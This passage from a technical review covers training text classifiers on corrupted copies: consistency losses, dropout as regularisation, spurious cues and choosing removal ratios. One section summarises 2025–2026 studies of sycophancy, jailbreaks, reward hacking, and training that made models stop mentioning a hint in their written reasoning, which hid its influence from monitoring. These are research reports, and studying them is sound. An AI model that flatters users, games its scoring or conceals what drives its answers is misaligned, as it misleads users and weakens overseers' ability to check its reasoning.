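P(p₁ ≠ p₂) = e₁ + e₂ − 2P(both wrong).

Suppose each prediction is wrong on 20% of examples, whichever label is correct. If the mistakes are independent, both predictions are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of examples, and they disagree on 20 + 20 − 8 = 32%, which is more than 20%, so the bound holds. If the mistakes always coincide, both predictions are wrong on 20% of examples but never disagree, so the bound fails.

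Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2002), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, which Shen and colleagues cite, do state conditions. The first is that the two views must be independent given the label, meaning that once the label is known, one view provides no further information about the other. In their example, the views are a phrase and the words around it. If the phrase names a person, the particular name may reveal little about the rest of the sentence. They call this assumption "rather strong" and say that in practice it is at best approximately true.

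Second, when the second classifier predicts "negative", the first must do the same more than half the time, and likewise for "positive". This excludes the constant classifier, which never predicts one of the labels. Even then, agreement establishes the labels only up to a renaming. Two classifiers that both swap "positive" and "negative" agree as often as two correct ones, so some labelled data is needed to determine which label is which.

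Their bound is also looser than the version in the Cutoff paper. Of the examples to which the second classifier gives a particular label, let d be the share on which the first classifier disagrees. With unlimited data, the first classifier's error rate for that label is at most d/(1 − 2d), which is 12.5% when d is 10% but 75% when d is 30%.

Corrupted copies of one sentence do not meet the independence condition. Suppose token cutoff removes 15% of the tokens from each of two copies of a positive review. If the word "charisma" appears in one copy, it has an 85% chance of appearing in the other. Under independence, the chance would be no higher than for any other positive review, and few of those contain the word. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their views overlap, unlike those in co-training, but do not say what this means for the bound.

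Removing more text would reduce the overlap between two copies but would not make them independent given the label. The copies must share tokens unless each loses at least half of them, and even two halves with no words in common describe the same film and come from the same writer. *Multi-View Learning in the Presence of View Disagreement* (2012) states that multi-view methods that maximise agreement also require each view to be sufficient to classify the example by itself. Half a review often doesn't contain enough information for that.

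Cutoff has a label for every training example, so the cross-entropy terms prevent the model from giving a constant answer or swapping the labels. However, they do not make its mistakes on two copies independent. In the earlier example of a classifier that judges film reviews by genre, the word "horror" would survive in both copies 72% of the time at r = 0.15. The model would then make the same prediction for both copies because of the genre word, and the consistency loss would not discourage this.

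The consistency loss can still help when one copy contains evidence that another lacks. If the model's prediction is confident on the original because of "charisma", but uncertain on a copy without that word, the loss trains the model to use evidence in the rest of the sentence. However, cross-entropy on the copy already does this when the label is known, which fits the small gain on MNLI.

### UDA and R-Drop

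A consistency loss does not require a label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled text. In 2019, Xie and colleagues introduced Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), which combines cross-entropy on a labelled dataset with a consistency loss on a larger unlabelled one. For each unlabelled text, UDA treats the model's prediction for the original as a fixed target and trains the model to match it on an altered copy, often made by back-translation. The Jensen-Shannon loss has no fixed target, so a copy that has lost the evidence for its label can also make the model less confident about the original.

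R-Drop, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2021, passes each unchanged example through the network twice with ordinary dropout switched on, so the two predictions differ slightly. The training loss is the cross-entropy of both predictions plus the average of KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) and KL(p₂ ‖ p₁), multiplied by a weight. Since the text stays intact, R-Drop cannot make its label wrong. But it also never hides a whole word, so it does less to train the model to use other evidence in the text.

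The table applies each loss to the predictions from the earlier example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). For UDA, the first is the target.

| Method | Why the predictions differ | Comparison | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | part of the input is missing | each prediction with the average | 0.063 |
| UDA | the text is altered, for example by back-translation | copy with a fixed prediction for the original | 0.226 |
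| R-Drop | dropout zeroes different internal values | each prediction with the other, in both directions | 0.269 |

The loss for the same pair of predictions is about four times as large under R-Drop as under Cutoff, so a weight that works for one method may not suit the other. The difference grows when the predictions conflict. For the predictions (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the Jensen-Shannon loss is 0.64, close to its maximum, while the KL divergence is 4.5 in either direction. A badly damaged copy can therefore affect training more under the KL losses than under the Jensen-Shannon loss.

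### Consistency training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied consistency losses to reward models, which score a language model's responses and are often used to train it. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found that small changes in wording could change which of two responses a reward model scored higher. They built a test from 28 kinds of changes that should not affect the ranking, including paraphrases, typing errors and the deletion of a random word. They then compared ordinary training with two remedies. One added paraphrases to the training data, and the other penalised the model for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently.

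The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the better response, first on the original texts and then on the altered ones.

| Type of task | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
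| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

On altered texts, the penalty gave higher accuracy than extra data in all four categories, by 0.5 to 3.1 points. That is a much larger gain than the consistency loss gave on MNLI. The penalty also helped with changes the model had not trained on. In the Chat category, it cut the average drop in accuracy on changes other than paraphrasing from 15.9 points to 8.3. But it lowered accuracy on the original texts in all four categories, by up to 5.7 points. On Safety, the model with the penalty was less accurate than the ordinary model on both original and altered texts, and its accuracy dropped less only because it started lower.

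Another use of corrupted copies is to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a question the same way with and without the user's opinion. The corrupted copy contains extra text, such as a remark that the user likes answer A, but the correct answer is unchanged. In one version, bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers the plain question and is then trained to give that same response when the prompt includes the opinion. As in UDA, the target is the model's output on the original.

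This method raised the share of questions on which Google's Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 67.8% to 79.5%, and its accuracy on the plain questions rose from 81.4% to 82.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 86.0% to 89.2%, but accuracy fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. Irpan and colleagues note that the method assumes the model already behaves well on the plain prompt, and that it could make a model consistently unsafe if it doesn't.

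Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user proposed a correct answer to an arithmetic problem and the model confirmed it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too. Bias-augmented consistency training then raised the sycophancy rate by 10.0 percentage points on average, although the effect varied in direction between runs and was not statistically significant. A version that matches the models' internal activations raised it by 18.8 points, with increases in 90% of runs. Africa and Mani explain that the models' responses to plain prompts were often already sycophantic, so training spread the sycophancy to more prompts.

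Africa and Mani also tested a spurious cue in restaurant reviews, where mentions of "ambiance" coincided with particular ratings in the training data and the pattern reversed at test time. Across 173 runs with methods that train a model on its own selected or revised outputs, reliance on the cue fell in about half. However, both consistency training methods that had increased sycophancy reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by about 50 points. They suggest that reward hacking varies from one response to the next, whereas sycophancy is a stable habit that training for consistency reinforces.

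A developer must also decide which parts of the two responses should match. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a drawback to matching the whole response. The response to the plain question never mentions the user's hint, so a model trained to copy that response also learns not to mention the hint. In two open-weight models, bias-augmented consistency training made mentions of the hint much rarer, even on questions where the hint had changed the answer. This made the models' written reasoning less useful for detecting the hint's influence.

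Their alternative matches only how often a behaviour occurs. If a model chooses the suggested wrong answer in 40% of responses with the hint and 5% without it, training rewards responses that bring the first rate closer to the second, and does not constrain their wording. On kinds of hints absent from training, this reduced the hints' influence as much as the older method in one model and more in the other. The models did not mention the hints significantly less often. The method needed only 64 training questions instead of about 2,000, but the model had to write 256 responses to each one.

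## Why removing information can improve generalisation

The multi-view argument for consistency losses requires a kind of independence that corrupted copies of one text do not have. The copies can help even without a consistency loss, because randomly removing inputs penalises a model for relying heavily on any one of them. For a linear model, this penalty has an exact formula.

### Noise as a penalty on the weights

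Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, studied a milder form of corruption, adding a small random number to every input value. On average, this has the same effect as training on clean inputs with an extra penalty on the network's squared gradients, which measure how sharply the output changes when an input changes. The penalty is a form of regularisation, meaning that it discourages the network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Bishop's proof assumes small noise, so it does not cover setting a value to zero, which can be a large change.

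Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived the penalty for removal. The simplest case is a model that predicts a number y from a weighted sum of features, such as word counts:

ŷ = Σ wⱼxⱼ, with loss (y − ŷ)².

During training, a program sets each feature to zero with probability r and divides the others by 1 − r, as dropout does, so the corrupted feature x̃ⱼ still equals xⱼ on average. Its variance is

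(1 − r) × xⱼ²/(1 − r)² − xⱼ² = xⱼ² r/(1 − r).

The average squared error of a random prediction equals the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Since the program removes each feature independently, the variances add up, each multiplied by wⱼ²:

E(y − Σ wⱼx̃ⱼ)² = (y − Σ wⱼxⱼ)² + r/(1 − r) Σ wⱼ²xⱼ².

The first term is the ordinary loss on the intact example, and the second is the penalty. The factor r/(1 − r) is 0.18 at r = 0.15, 1 at r = 0.5 and 9 at r = 0.9. Training on each original as well as one corrupted copy halves the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary loss.

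### Two redundant cues

Suppose that two features always have the same value, and that both equal 1 in an example whose target is also 1. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both predict 1, so the ordinary loss is zero either way. The penalties differ:

(1, 0): r/(1 − r) × (1² + 0²) = r/(1 − r)

(0.5, 0.5): r/(1 − r) × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5 × r/(1 − r).

At r = 0.5, the program doubles every feature it keeps. With weights (1, 0), the model predicts 0 if the first feature is missing and 2 if it is present. The correct value is 1, so the squared error is always 1. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the model predicts 0 in a quarter of copies, 2 in another quarter and 1 in the remaining half, so the average squared error is 0.5. With k identical features, spreading the weight evenly reduces the penalty to 1/k of what it is when one feature has all the weight.

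The penalty also shrinks the weights overall. For two identical features at r = 0.5, the total loss is lowest when each weight is 1/3, which gives a prediction of 0.67 on the intact example instead of 1. This estimate is less accurate, but a classifier that uses only the sign of the prediction would give the same label.

A model that has learned several redundant cues can still predict the label when one of them is missing from new data. *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (Zhang and Bottou, 2024) describes a classifier with n features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. Once the model has learned to use one, the loss is near zero, so almost no gradient remains for learning the others. If the test data lack that feature, the model fails, although the other features would have been enough. Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned image models while dropping about 90% of the values in the last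 layer before the output. Average out-of-distribution accuracy over four datasets rose from 72.0% to 74.0% for one network and from 70.5% to 71.4% for a larger one.

Storing the same information several times may leave less room for other information. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that small networks trained on several logical tasks at once represented up to 50% fewer distinct features with dropout than without it. Its proposed explanation is that the networks used their limited capacity for redundant copies of important features and discarded less essential ones. The effect was strongest in the narrowest networks and weaker in larger ones, so it may matter little for a model the size of BERT.

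### Rare words and deeper networks

For logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability p, the penalty is approximately

½ × r/(1 − r) × Σ p(1 − p) wⱼ²xⱼ²,

summed over all examples and features. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.05 when it is 95% confident. A word that is absent from a text has xⱼ = 0 and adds nothing. A rare word can therefore have a large weight at little cost, provided that the model is confident in the few texts where the word occurs.

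Wager and colleagues tested this with simulated data containing 50 useful features, each present in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always present. They compared removal with L2 regularisation, which penalises every squared weight equally. Where at least one useful feature was present, accuracy was 73% with removal and 66% with L2. Over all examples, accuracy was 55% with removal and 53% with L2, because most examples contained no useful feature.

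The formula is less reliable outside linear regression. In *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014), Helmbold and Long prove that the exact penalty for logistic regression can fall as a weight grows. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) shows that with several layers, unlike in the linear case, the penalty can be negative and can depend on the labels. These results concern dropout on a network's units, but they are enough reason not to expect a fine-tuned transformer to follow the linear formula closely.

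Even in linear models, a penalty can push the weights away from the best solution. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) found that random masking partly evens out the differences between directions in which the data vary a lot and those in which they vary little. This reduces overfitting but can also add bias. The bias is often harmful when a model with more parameters than training examples predicts a number, but often harmless in classification, where an inaccurate prediction can still fall on the correct side of the boundary.

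### Altitude training

*Altitude Training* (Wager, Fithian and colleagues, 2014) gives another explanation of why removing words during training can help linear classifiers that use word counts and ignore word order. In the paper's analogy, a classifier that copes with missing words should do better on complete documents, just as an athlete who runs well in thin air runs better at sea level.

The analysis assumes a model of how documents are generated. Each document has a label and a topic that depends on the label. The topic sets the average number of times each word in the vocabulary occurs, and the actual count follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with that average. Once the topic is fixed, the word counts are independent.

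The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a document and predicts the label from the sign of the total. In a long document, this total is approximately normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the correct label is positive, the chance of an error is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing each word with probability r multiplies both the mean and the variance by 1 − r. The standard deviation is therefore multiplied by √(1 − r), so μ/σ falls by the same factor and errors become more common.

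For μ = 2.5, σ = 1 and r = 0.5, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.77. The classifier errs on about 3.9% of the shortened documents but only 0.6% of the complete ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a correction for short documents, the general relationship is

error on complete documents ≈ (error on shortened documents)^(1/(1−r)).

At r = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so halving the error on shortened documents cuts the error on complete documents to about a quarter of its previous value.

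Wager and colleagues use this to bound the excess error, which is the gap between the trained classifier and the best one that the same training method could produce with unlimited data. For a vocabulary of d words and n training documents, the excess error is at most of order

(√(d/n))^(1/(1−r)) + 1/√λ,

again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here λ is the average document length, taken for the topic with the shortest documents. The standard bound without removal is of order √(d/n). With 100 training documents per vocabulary word, √(d/n) is 0.1, and removal at r = 0.5 reduces this term to 0.01. The constants grow as r approaches 1, so removing nearly everything does not bring the error to zero.

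The term 1/√λ makes the bound weak for short texts. It is about 0.03 for documents of 1,000 words but 0.3 for texts of 11 words, about the average length of an SST-2 example. The proof also assumes that the evidence is spread over many words, with no word's weight much larger than the rest. A review whose label depends on the single word "loved" does not fit that assumption.

A small excess error is useful only if the best classifier for shortened documents is also good on complete ones. Wager and colleagues prove that the ideal decision boundary stays the same if average document length does not depend on the topic. Let v be a particular set of word counts. Before removal, the probability of v under topic τ is proportional to

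e^(−λ_τ) Π (λ_τⱼ)^(vⱼ),

where λ_τⱼ is the rate of word j and λ_τ is the average length of a document on that topic. Removal multiplies every rate by 1 − r, which gives

e^(−(1−r)λ_τ) (1 − r)^|v| Π (λ_τⱼ)^(vⱼ),

where |v| is the total number of words. If λ_τ is the same for every topic, the two expressions differ only by a factor that is also the same for every topic. It cancels when the labels are compared, so

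P(y | x̃ = v) = P(y | x = v).

A shortened document with the words v is then exactly as likely to be positive as a complete document with those words. If angry reviewers write longer reviews than happy ones, the factor does not cancel, because a shortened negative review can be as long as a complete positive one.

This result applies to the ideal boundary, which may be curved. The best straight boundary for shortened documents can differ from the best one for complete documents, so training on complete documents does better given enough data. On film reviews, the advantage of removing text shrank as the training set grew.

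The model also leaves out word order. It treats "not" as one more independent count, so it can't represent a case where deleting "not" reverses the meaning of "good". The bound applies to test documents from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't directly cover out-of-distribution accuracy.

### When one of the cues is spurious

The linear penalty depends on the weights and the feature values, not on why a feature goes with the label, so it spreads weight over spurious and genuine cues alike. Suppose one of the two identical features is genuine and the other is spurious, and the spurious one reverses in new data. The table shows how the weights that training favours depend on what the program removes.

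| Features the program removes | Weights favoured (genuine, spurious) | Result when the spurious cue reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | any pair adding up to 1 | depends on the pair |
| Both, independently | equal | the cues cancel out |
| Only the spurious one | (1, 0) | always correct |
| Only the genuine one | (0, 1) | always wrong |

Removing spurious and genuine cues at random helps a model that would otherwise have used only the spurious cue, but hurts one that would have used only the genuine cue.

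Plain training often favours the spurious cue, because it can be easier to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for a small neural network. The label depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, so neither condition alone determines it. A spurious feature predicts the label directly but imperfectly. When that feature is present, an amount of data that would otherwise be enough to learn the true rule is no longer enough.

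Removing information can also make a model rely on a spurious cue that it would not use after plain training. For example, suppose a classifier of film reviews has two features, sentiment and genre, each equal to 1 or −1. Sentiment always matches the label, while genre matches it in 80% of reviews. With unlimited data, plain linear regression puts all the weight on sentiment. The table gives the weights that minimise the average loss on corrupted copies.

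| r | Weight on sentiment | Weight on genre | Genre as a share of sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 56% |

The weight on genre rises because some copies lose the sentiment cue and keep the genre, about 13% of copies at r = 0.15 and 25% at r = 0.5. In those copies genre is the only evidence left, and it predicts the label correctly four times out of five, so using it reduces the training loss.

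With one spurious cue, this classifier still labels every intact review correctly, since sentiment has the larger weight. With three cues whose errors are independent, the weights at r = 0.5 are 0.38 for sentiment and 0.14 for each cue (0.41 in total). The classifier therefore mislabels a review whenever all three cues are misleading. This happens for 0.8% of reviews in the training distribution, but for 51% on a site where each cue matches the label only 20% of the time. Plain regression would have made no errors on either set of reviews.

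Kaushik and colleagues' deletion experiment with film reviews shows that real text contains enough spurious evidence for this to happen. On an image benchmark with spurious features, *Continual Feature Selection* (2022) tried ordinary dropout just before the output layer at rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but none improved accuracy.

### The causal account

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, argue that augmentation can imitate a causal intervention, in which an experimenter sets a feature independently of everything else. When a feature is spurious, meaning that it correlates with the label but does not affect it, varying it in this way weakens the correlation.

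Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) develop this idea for text in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. One of their tasks is to predict a patient's condition from clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style becomes a spurious cue for the condition. In their model, a note depends on both the patient's condition and the caregiver, and the correlation between the two can change arbitrarily between hospitals.

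They prove that the best classifier for data in which caregivers are assigned at random uses only the information about the condition. Its error rate stays the same however the correlation between caregiver and label changes, and no other classifier has a lower worst-case error. The ideal augmentation would therefore add, for every patient, the note that each of the other caregivers would have written. Random word removal leaves the correlation unchanged, because a note with 15% of its words missing still has the same caregiver and label as the original.

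Feder and colleagues tested their approach on restaurant reviews, using training data selected so that mentioning food correlated with the rating. On test data without that correlation, a plain classifier was 64% accurate. Accuracy fell to 62% when they added reviews that a language model had written without regard to the causal structure, and rose to 75% when they instead added reviews rewritten to vary the mention of food. On clinical notes from other hospitals, examples written without regard to the causal structure did help, though less than the causal method. Neither experiment tested random removal, but the restaurant result shows that extra variety alone can fail to help.

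In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) specify when augmentation improves estimation in a linear model with normally distributed variables. Suppose that y depends on the inputs through a function f, and a hidden factor influences both the inputs and y, creating a spurious correlation. The augmentation must be outcome-invariant, meaning it changes the inputs only in directions that leave f unchanged. With unlimited data, training on such copies never gives a worse estimate of f than training without augmentation, and it gives a better one only if the changes affect the spurious features. Akbar and colleagues note that choosing such changes may require knowledge of the subject.

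This guarantee does not cover random word removal, since some of the removed words affect the correct label. In the table of two identical cues, an outcome-invariant augmentation would remove only the spurious feature. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) argues similarly for changing only the spurious features that vary between domains and preserving the features that help to predict the outcome.

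Undirected changes can still help if they disrupt the spurious cue more than the genuine one. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) added an artificial mark to photographs of cats and dogs, in positions that depended on the class. Randomly shifting the images made the mark harder to learn and could improve test accuracy, even when its positions in the two classes stayed separate. But in *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024), common image augmentations used in pretraining made a later classifier rely more on spurious features, such as the background behind a bird.

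*MaskTune* (2022) trains an image classifier, hides the parts of each image that the classifier relies on most, rather than random parts, and then trains it further on what remains. This works against a spurious cue if the classifier learned that cue first, but if it had already learned the genuine cue, the procedure would hide the evidence it should be using.

How much random removal disrupts a cue depends partly on how often the cue occurs and how many words it needs. If each word is removed independently with probability r, a one-word cue that appears k times survives at least once with probability 1 − rᵏ, while a cue that appears once and needs m particular words survives with probability (1 − r)ᵐ. At r = 0.15, a review that mentions "horror" three times keeps at least one mention in 99.7% of copies, but a single "not good" stays whole in only 72%.

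## Choosing how much to remove

A developer who trains on corrupted copies has to choose the removal ratio r. If r is too small, the copies add little to the originals, and if it is too large, they lose the evidence for the label. Developers usually choose r by grid search, or sweep, in which they train one model for each of several ratios and keep the ratio whose model scores best on a development set of labelled examples left out of training.

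### Sweeps for Cutoff and HiddenCut

Shen and colleagues tried ratios of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for each form of Cutoff on MNLI. Token cutoff did best at 0.15, feature cutoff at 0.2 and span cutoff at 0.1. In a 20-token text, these ratios mean removing three separate tokens for token cutoff and two neighbouring tokens for span cutoff. Larger ratios tended to give smaller gains, perhaps because the original label no longer fitted as many of the copies.

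The order of the three ratios makes sense. Feature cutoff leaves part of every word, so it can remove more before a text becomes unreadable. Span cutoff can remove less because it also removes the neighbouring words that would help a reader guess a missing one. But the best ratio for tokens is only one grid step from the other two, so a small change in the scores could reverse the order.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar sweep for HiddenCut, also on MNLI. The first column of results is for RoBERTa-base without HiddenCut.

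| r | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy (%) | 87.6 | 88.07 | 88.23 | 88.13 | 88.07 | 87.64 |

HiddenCut's second setting is the size of the pool of high-attention tokens from which it draws the start of each span. A pool of 0.4 contains the top 40% of tokens, or eight in a 20-token review. Chen and colleagues varied this setting on SST-2.

| Pool size | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
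|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 accuracy (%) | 95.18 | 95.30 | 95.76 | 95.46 |

HiddenCut explains the peak at 0.4 as a compromise between a small pool and a large one. With a small pool, the method keeps removing the same spans, so the copies vary little. A large pool includes almost every word except common ones like "the", so the choice is close to random.

### How much of this is noise?

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is about 0.33 percentage points for an accuracy near 88% on MNLI's 9,815 matched development examples.

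The HiddenCut scores from r = 0.05 to r = 0.3 lie within 0.16 points of each other, or about 16 sentence pairs, which is within the noise. The only larger drop is at r = 0.4, where the score is 0.59 points below the best, or about 58 pairs. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 0.46 points, so even this drop is only 1.3 standard errors.

The evidence on pool size is even weaker. SST-2 has 872 development examples, so the standard error of an accuracy near 95.5% is 0.70 points. The best and worst pool sizes differ by 0.58 points, or five examples.

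A paired comparison would be more sensitive, because both models answer the same questions and most of the questions are easy or hard for both. Let b be the number of examples that only the first model gets right, c the number that only the second gets right, and n the total. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and if the two models are equally accurate, its standard error is about

√(b + c) / n.

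A paired test depends only on the examples that exactly one of the two models gets right. Suppose that these make up 4% of the MNLI examples for the models trained at r = 0.1 and r = 0.4, so b + c is about 393. The standard error is then 0.20 points, and the fall of 0.59 points is 2.9 standard errors, which would be strong evidence of a real difference. At 8%, the fall would still be 2.1 standard errors. The gap between 0.1 and 0.3, however, would be only 0.8 standard errors even at 4%. A paired test might therefore confirm that 0.4 is too much, but it would probably not show which of the smaller ratios is best.

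Fine-tuning depends on random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same removal ratio can give a different score in another run. To compare ratios rather than two particular trained models, a developer would train several models at each ratio, using the same set of random seeds for each, and compare the scores seed by seed.

Picking the ratio with the highest score also exaggerates how good that ratio is. If four ratios are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points between runs, the best of the four will on average be 0.10 points above their mean. The HiddenCut score at r = 0.1 was 0.105 points above the mean of the four scores from 0.05 to 0.3, so chance could easily account for its lead. The sweep better supports the broader conclusion that any ratio from 0.05 to 0.3 raised accuracy by about half a point and a ratio of 0.4 did not.

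### Amount of data

Wei and Zou (2019) tested each of the four operations in *EDA* at ratios from 0.05 to 0.5, averaging results over five classification tasks. They used convolutional and recurrent networks, which are older designs than BERT. Random deletion helped most at low ratios and severely reduced accuracy at high ones. Synonym replacement also reduced accuracy at high ratios. Swapping worked well up to 0.2 and less well from 0.3, while insertion, which removes nothing, gave fairly steady gains throughout. A ratio of about 0.1 worked well for all four operations.

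Their recommended settings depend on the size of the training set:

| Training examples | Copies per example | r |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 or more | 4 | 0.1 |

EDA makes many mildly altered copies of each example in small datasets and fewer, more heavily altered copies in large ones. The number of copies varies much more than the proportion of words changed, which is always one of the two lowest values tested. EDA raised average accuracy by 3.0 points with 500 training examples and by 0.8 points with the full datasets. Wei and Zou expected little improvement for pretrained models such as BERT.

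Wang found the opposite relationship with data size in the task of deciding whether two questions have the same meaning, where small changes in wording matter more. The experiments used low editing rates and three kinds of network without pretraining. On Chinese questions, augmentation lowered average accuracy from 59.6% to 58.9% with 5,000 training pairs but raised it from 68.8% to 71.3% with 100,000. On English questions from Quora, it lowered accuracy from 65.4% to 63.4% with 10,000 pairs and began to help only at about 150,000. Wang suggests that a model needs enough original examples to learn to handle the misleading copies. The editing rate was the same throughout, so a lower rate might have avoided the losses, but the best rate for a small dataset of this kind may be zero.

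### Text length

Wei and Zou scale the number of edits with the length of the text because they expect longer texts to keep their label after more changes. The same ratio can affect short and long texts very differently. At r = 0.05, random deletion leaves a 10-word question unchanged in 60% of copies (0.95¹⁰), while a 326-word film review loses about 16 words.

A longer text is more likely to keep its label only if it repeats the evidence for that label. If each word is deleted independently with probability r, a cue that needs m particular words survives with probability (1 − r)ᵐ, however long the text is. A long review with ten separate complaints can lose several of them and still be negative. But if only one sentence in a long document answers a question, deleting that sentence removes the answer.

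*SpanDrop* (2022) deals with this second kind of task, where a small part of a long text determines the answer. It deletes randomly chosen parts and joins up the rest. An improved version, Beta-SpanDrop, also randomises the removal ratio using a beta-Bernoulli distribution, so some copies lose very little and others a great deal.

This keeps the evidence complete more often for the same average ratio. Suppose the answer depends on three spans and the average ratio is 0.15. With a fixed ratio, all three survive in 0.85³, or 61%, of copies. If the program instead draws the ratio for each copy from a beta distribution with parameters 0.15 and 0.85, which has the same average, the figure is

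0.85 × (1.85/2) × (2.85/3) ≈ 75%.

A sweep over fixed ratios would miss this option, because it compares averages and ignores how much the ratio varies between copies.

### Token masking in 2025

Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025), in *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, replaced random tokens with a mask during fine-tuning, at ratios from 0 to 0.5. They tested mBERT (a multilingual version of BERT) and two small generative models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B. The texts mix two languages within a sentence. One task is to label the language of each token, and the other is to judge the sentiment of the whole text. The score is weighted F1, which combines precision and recall, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

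Each cell gives the best ratio, followed by the score without masking and the score at that ratio. The Nepali-English results come from the models trained on Spanish-English text.

| Model | Language, Spanish-English | Language, Nepali-English | Sentiment, Spanish-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.1 (96.92 → 97.06) | 0.1 (73.85 → 75.85) | 0.5 (51.04 → 53.25) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.3 (93.56 → 93.94) | 0.5 (81.86 → 82.33) | 0.1 (49.18 → 53.99) |
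| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.1 and 0.2 (94.97 → 95.17) | 0.3 (80.24 → 83.20) | 0.1 (51.97 → 53.17) |

Xu and colleagues recommend a default masking ratio of 0.1. Masking at this ratio beat no masking in all nine comparisons, although one of the gains was only 0.02 points. The best ratio varied from 0.1 to 0.5. With only one score for each setting, it's hard to tell how much of that variation is noise.

They also conclude that larger models tolerate more masking, but the sentiment results suggest the opposite. mBERT, the smallest model, did best at a masking ratio of 0.5. At that ratio TinyLlama, the largest, scored 43.13, almost nine points below its score without masking.

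In part-of-speech tagging, where the model labels each word as a noun, verb or other type, more masking steadily lowered accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of labels (17). Another possible reason is that the model still has to tag the words it cannot see. Language identification also requires the model to label masked words, but their neighbours often have the same label.

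### Affinity, diversity and difficulty

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues introduced two measures for images, Affinity and Diversity, which describe how changing the ratio affects the copies. Affinity takes little compute to measure, because a developer can train one model on intact text and test it on development sets corrupted at each ratio. Diversity is a final training loss, so each ratio needs its own training run, which Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge takes as much work as measuring the final accuracy directly. The two measures can help explain why a ratio works, but they do not reduce the work of finding one.

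They also propose a measure of variety that needs no training, the entropy of the altered copies given the original. When all the possible copies are equally likely, this is the base-2 logarithm of their number, in bits. For a 20-token text, it changes with r as follows:

| r | Tokens removed | Token cutoff | Span cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 190 copies (7.6 bits) | 19 copies (4.2 bits) |
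| 0.2 | 4 | 4,845 copies (12.2 bits) | 17 copies (4.1 bits) |
| 0.4 | 8 | 125,970 copies (16.9 bits) | 13 copies (3.7 bits) |

Over this range, token cutoff can produce many more different copies as the ratio rises, but span cutoff can produce fewer, because a longer span has fewer places to start. Removing more text with span cutoff makes each copy harder without adding variety, which may be one reason why span cutoff's best ratio on MNLI was lower.

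In the image experiments, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that an augmentation improved accuracy only if it increased the number of different images in training. They also found that some augmentations that reduced accuracy when used throughout training improved it when switched off partway, so that the model finished training on intact images. A developer could test the same schedule on text by starting with a fairly high r and ending with r = 0.

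Affinity is an ambiguous guide for text, because a low value can mean either that the copies are usefully hard or that their labels are wrong. In *What Makes Better Augmentation Strategies?* (2022), Kim, Kang and colleagues separate the two by looking for copies that are "difficult but not too different". A copy is difficult if the classifier has low confidence on it, and not too different if its meaning stays close to the original's. Their method learns which alterations produce such copies while it trains the classifier. Once the classifier is confident on the originals, the method also gives more weight to the difficult copies.

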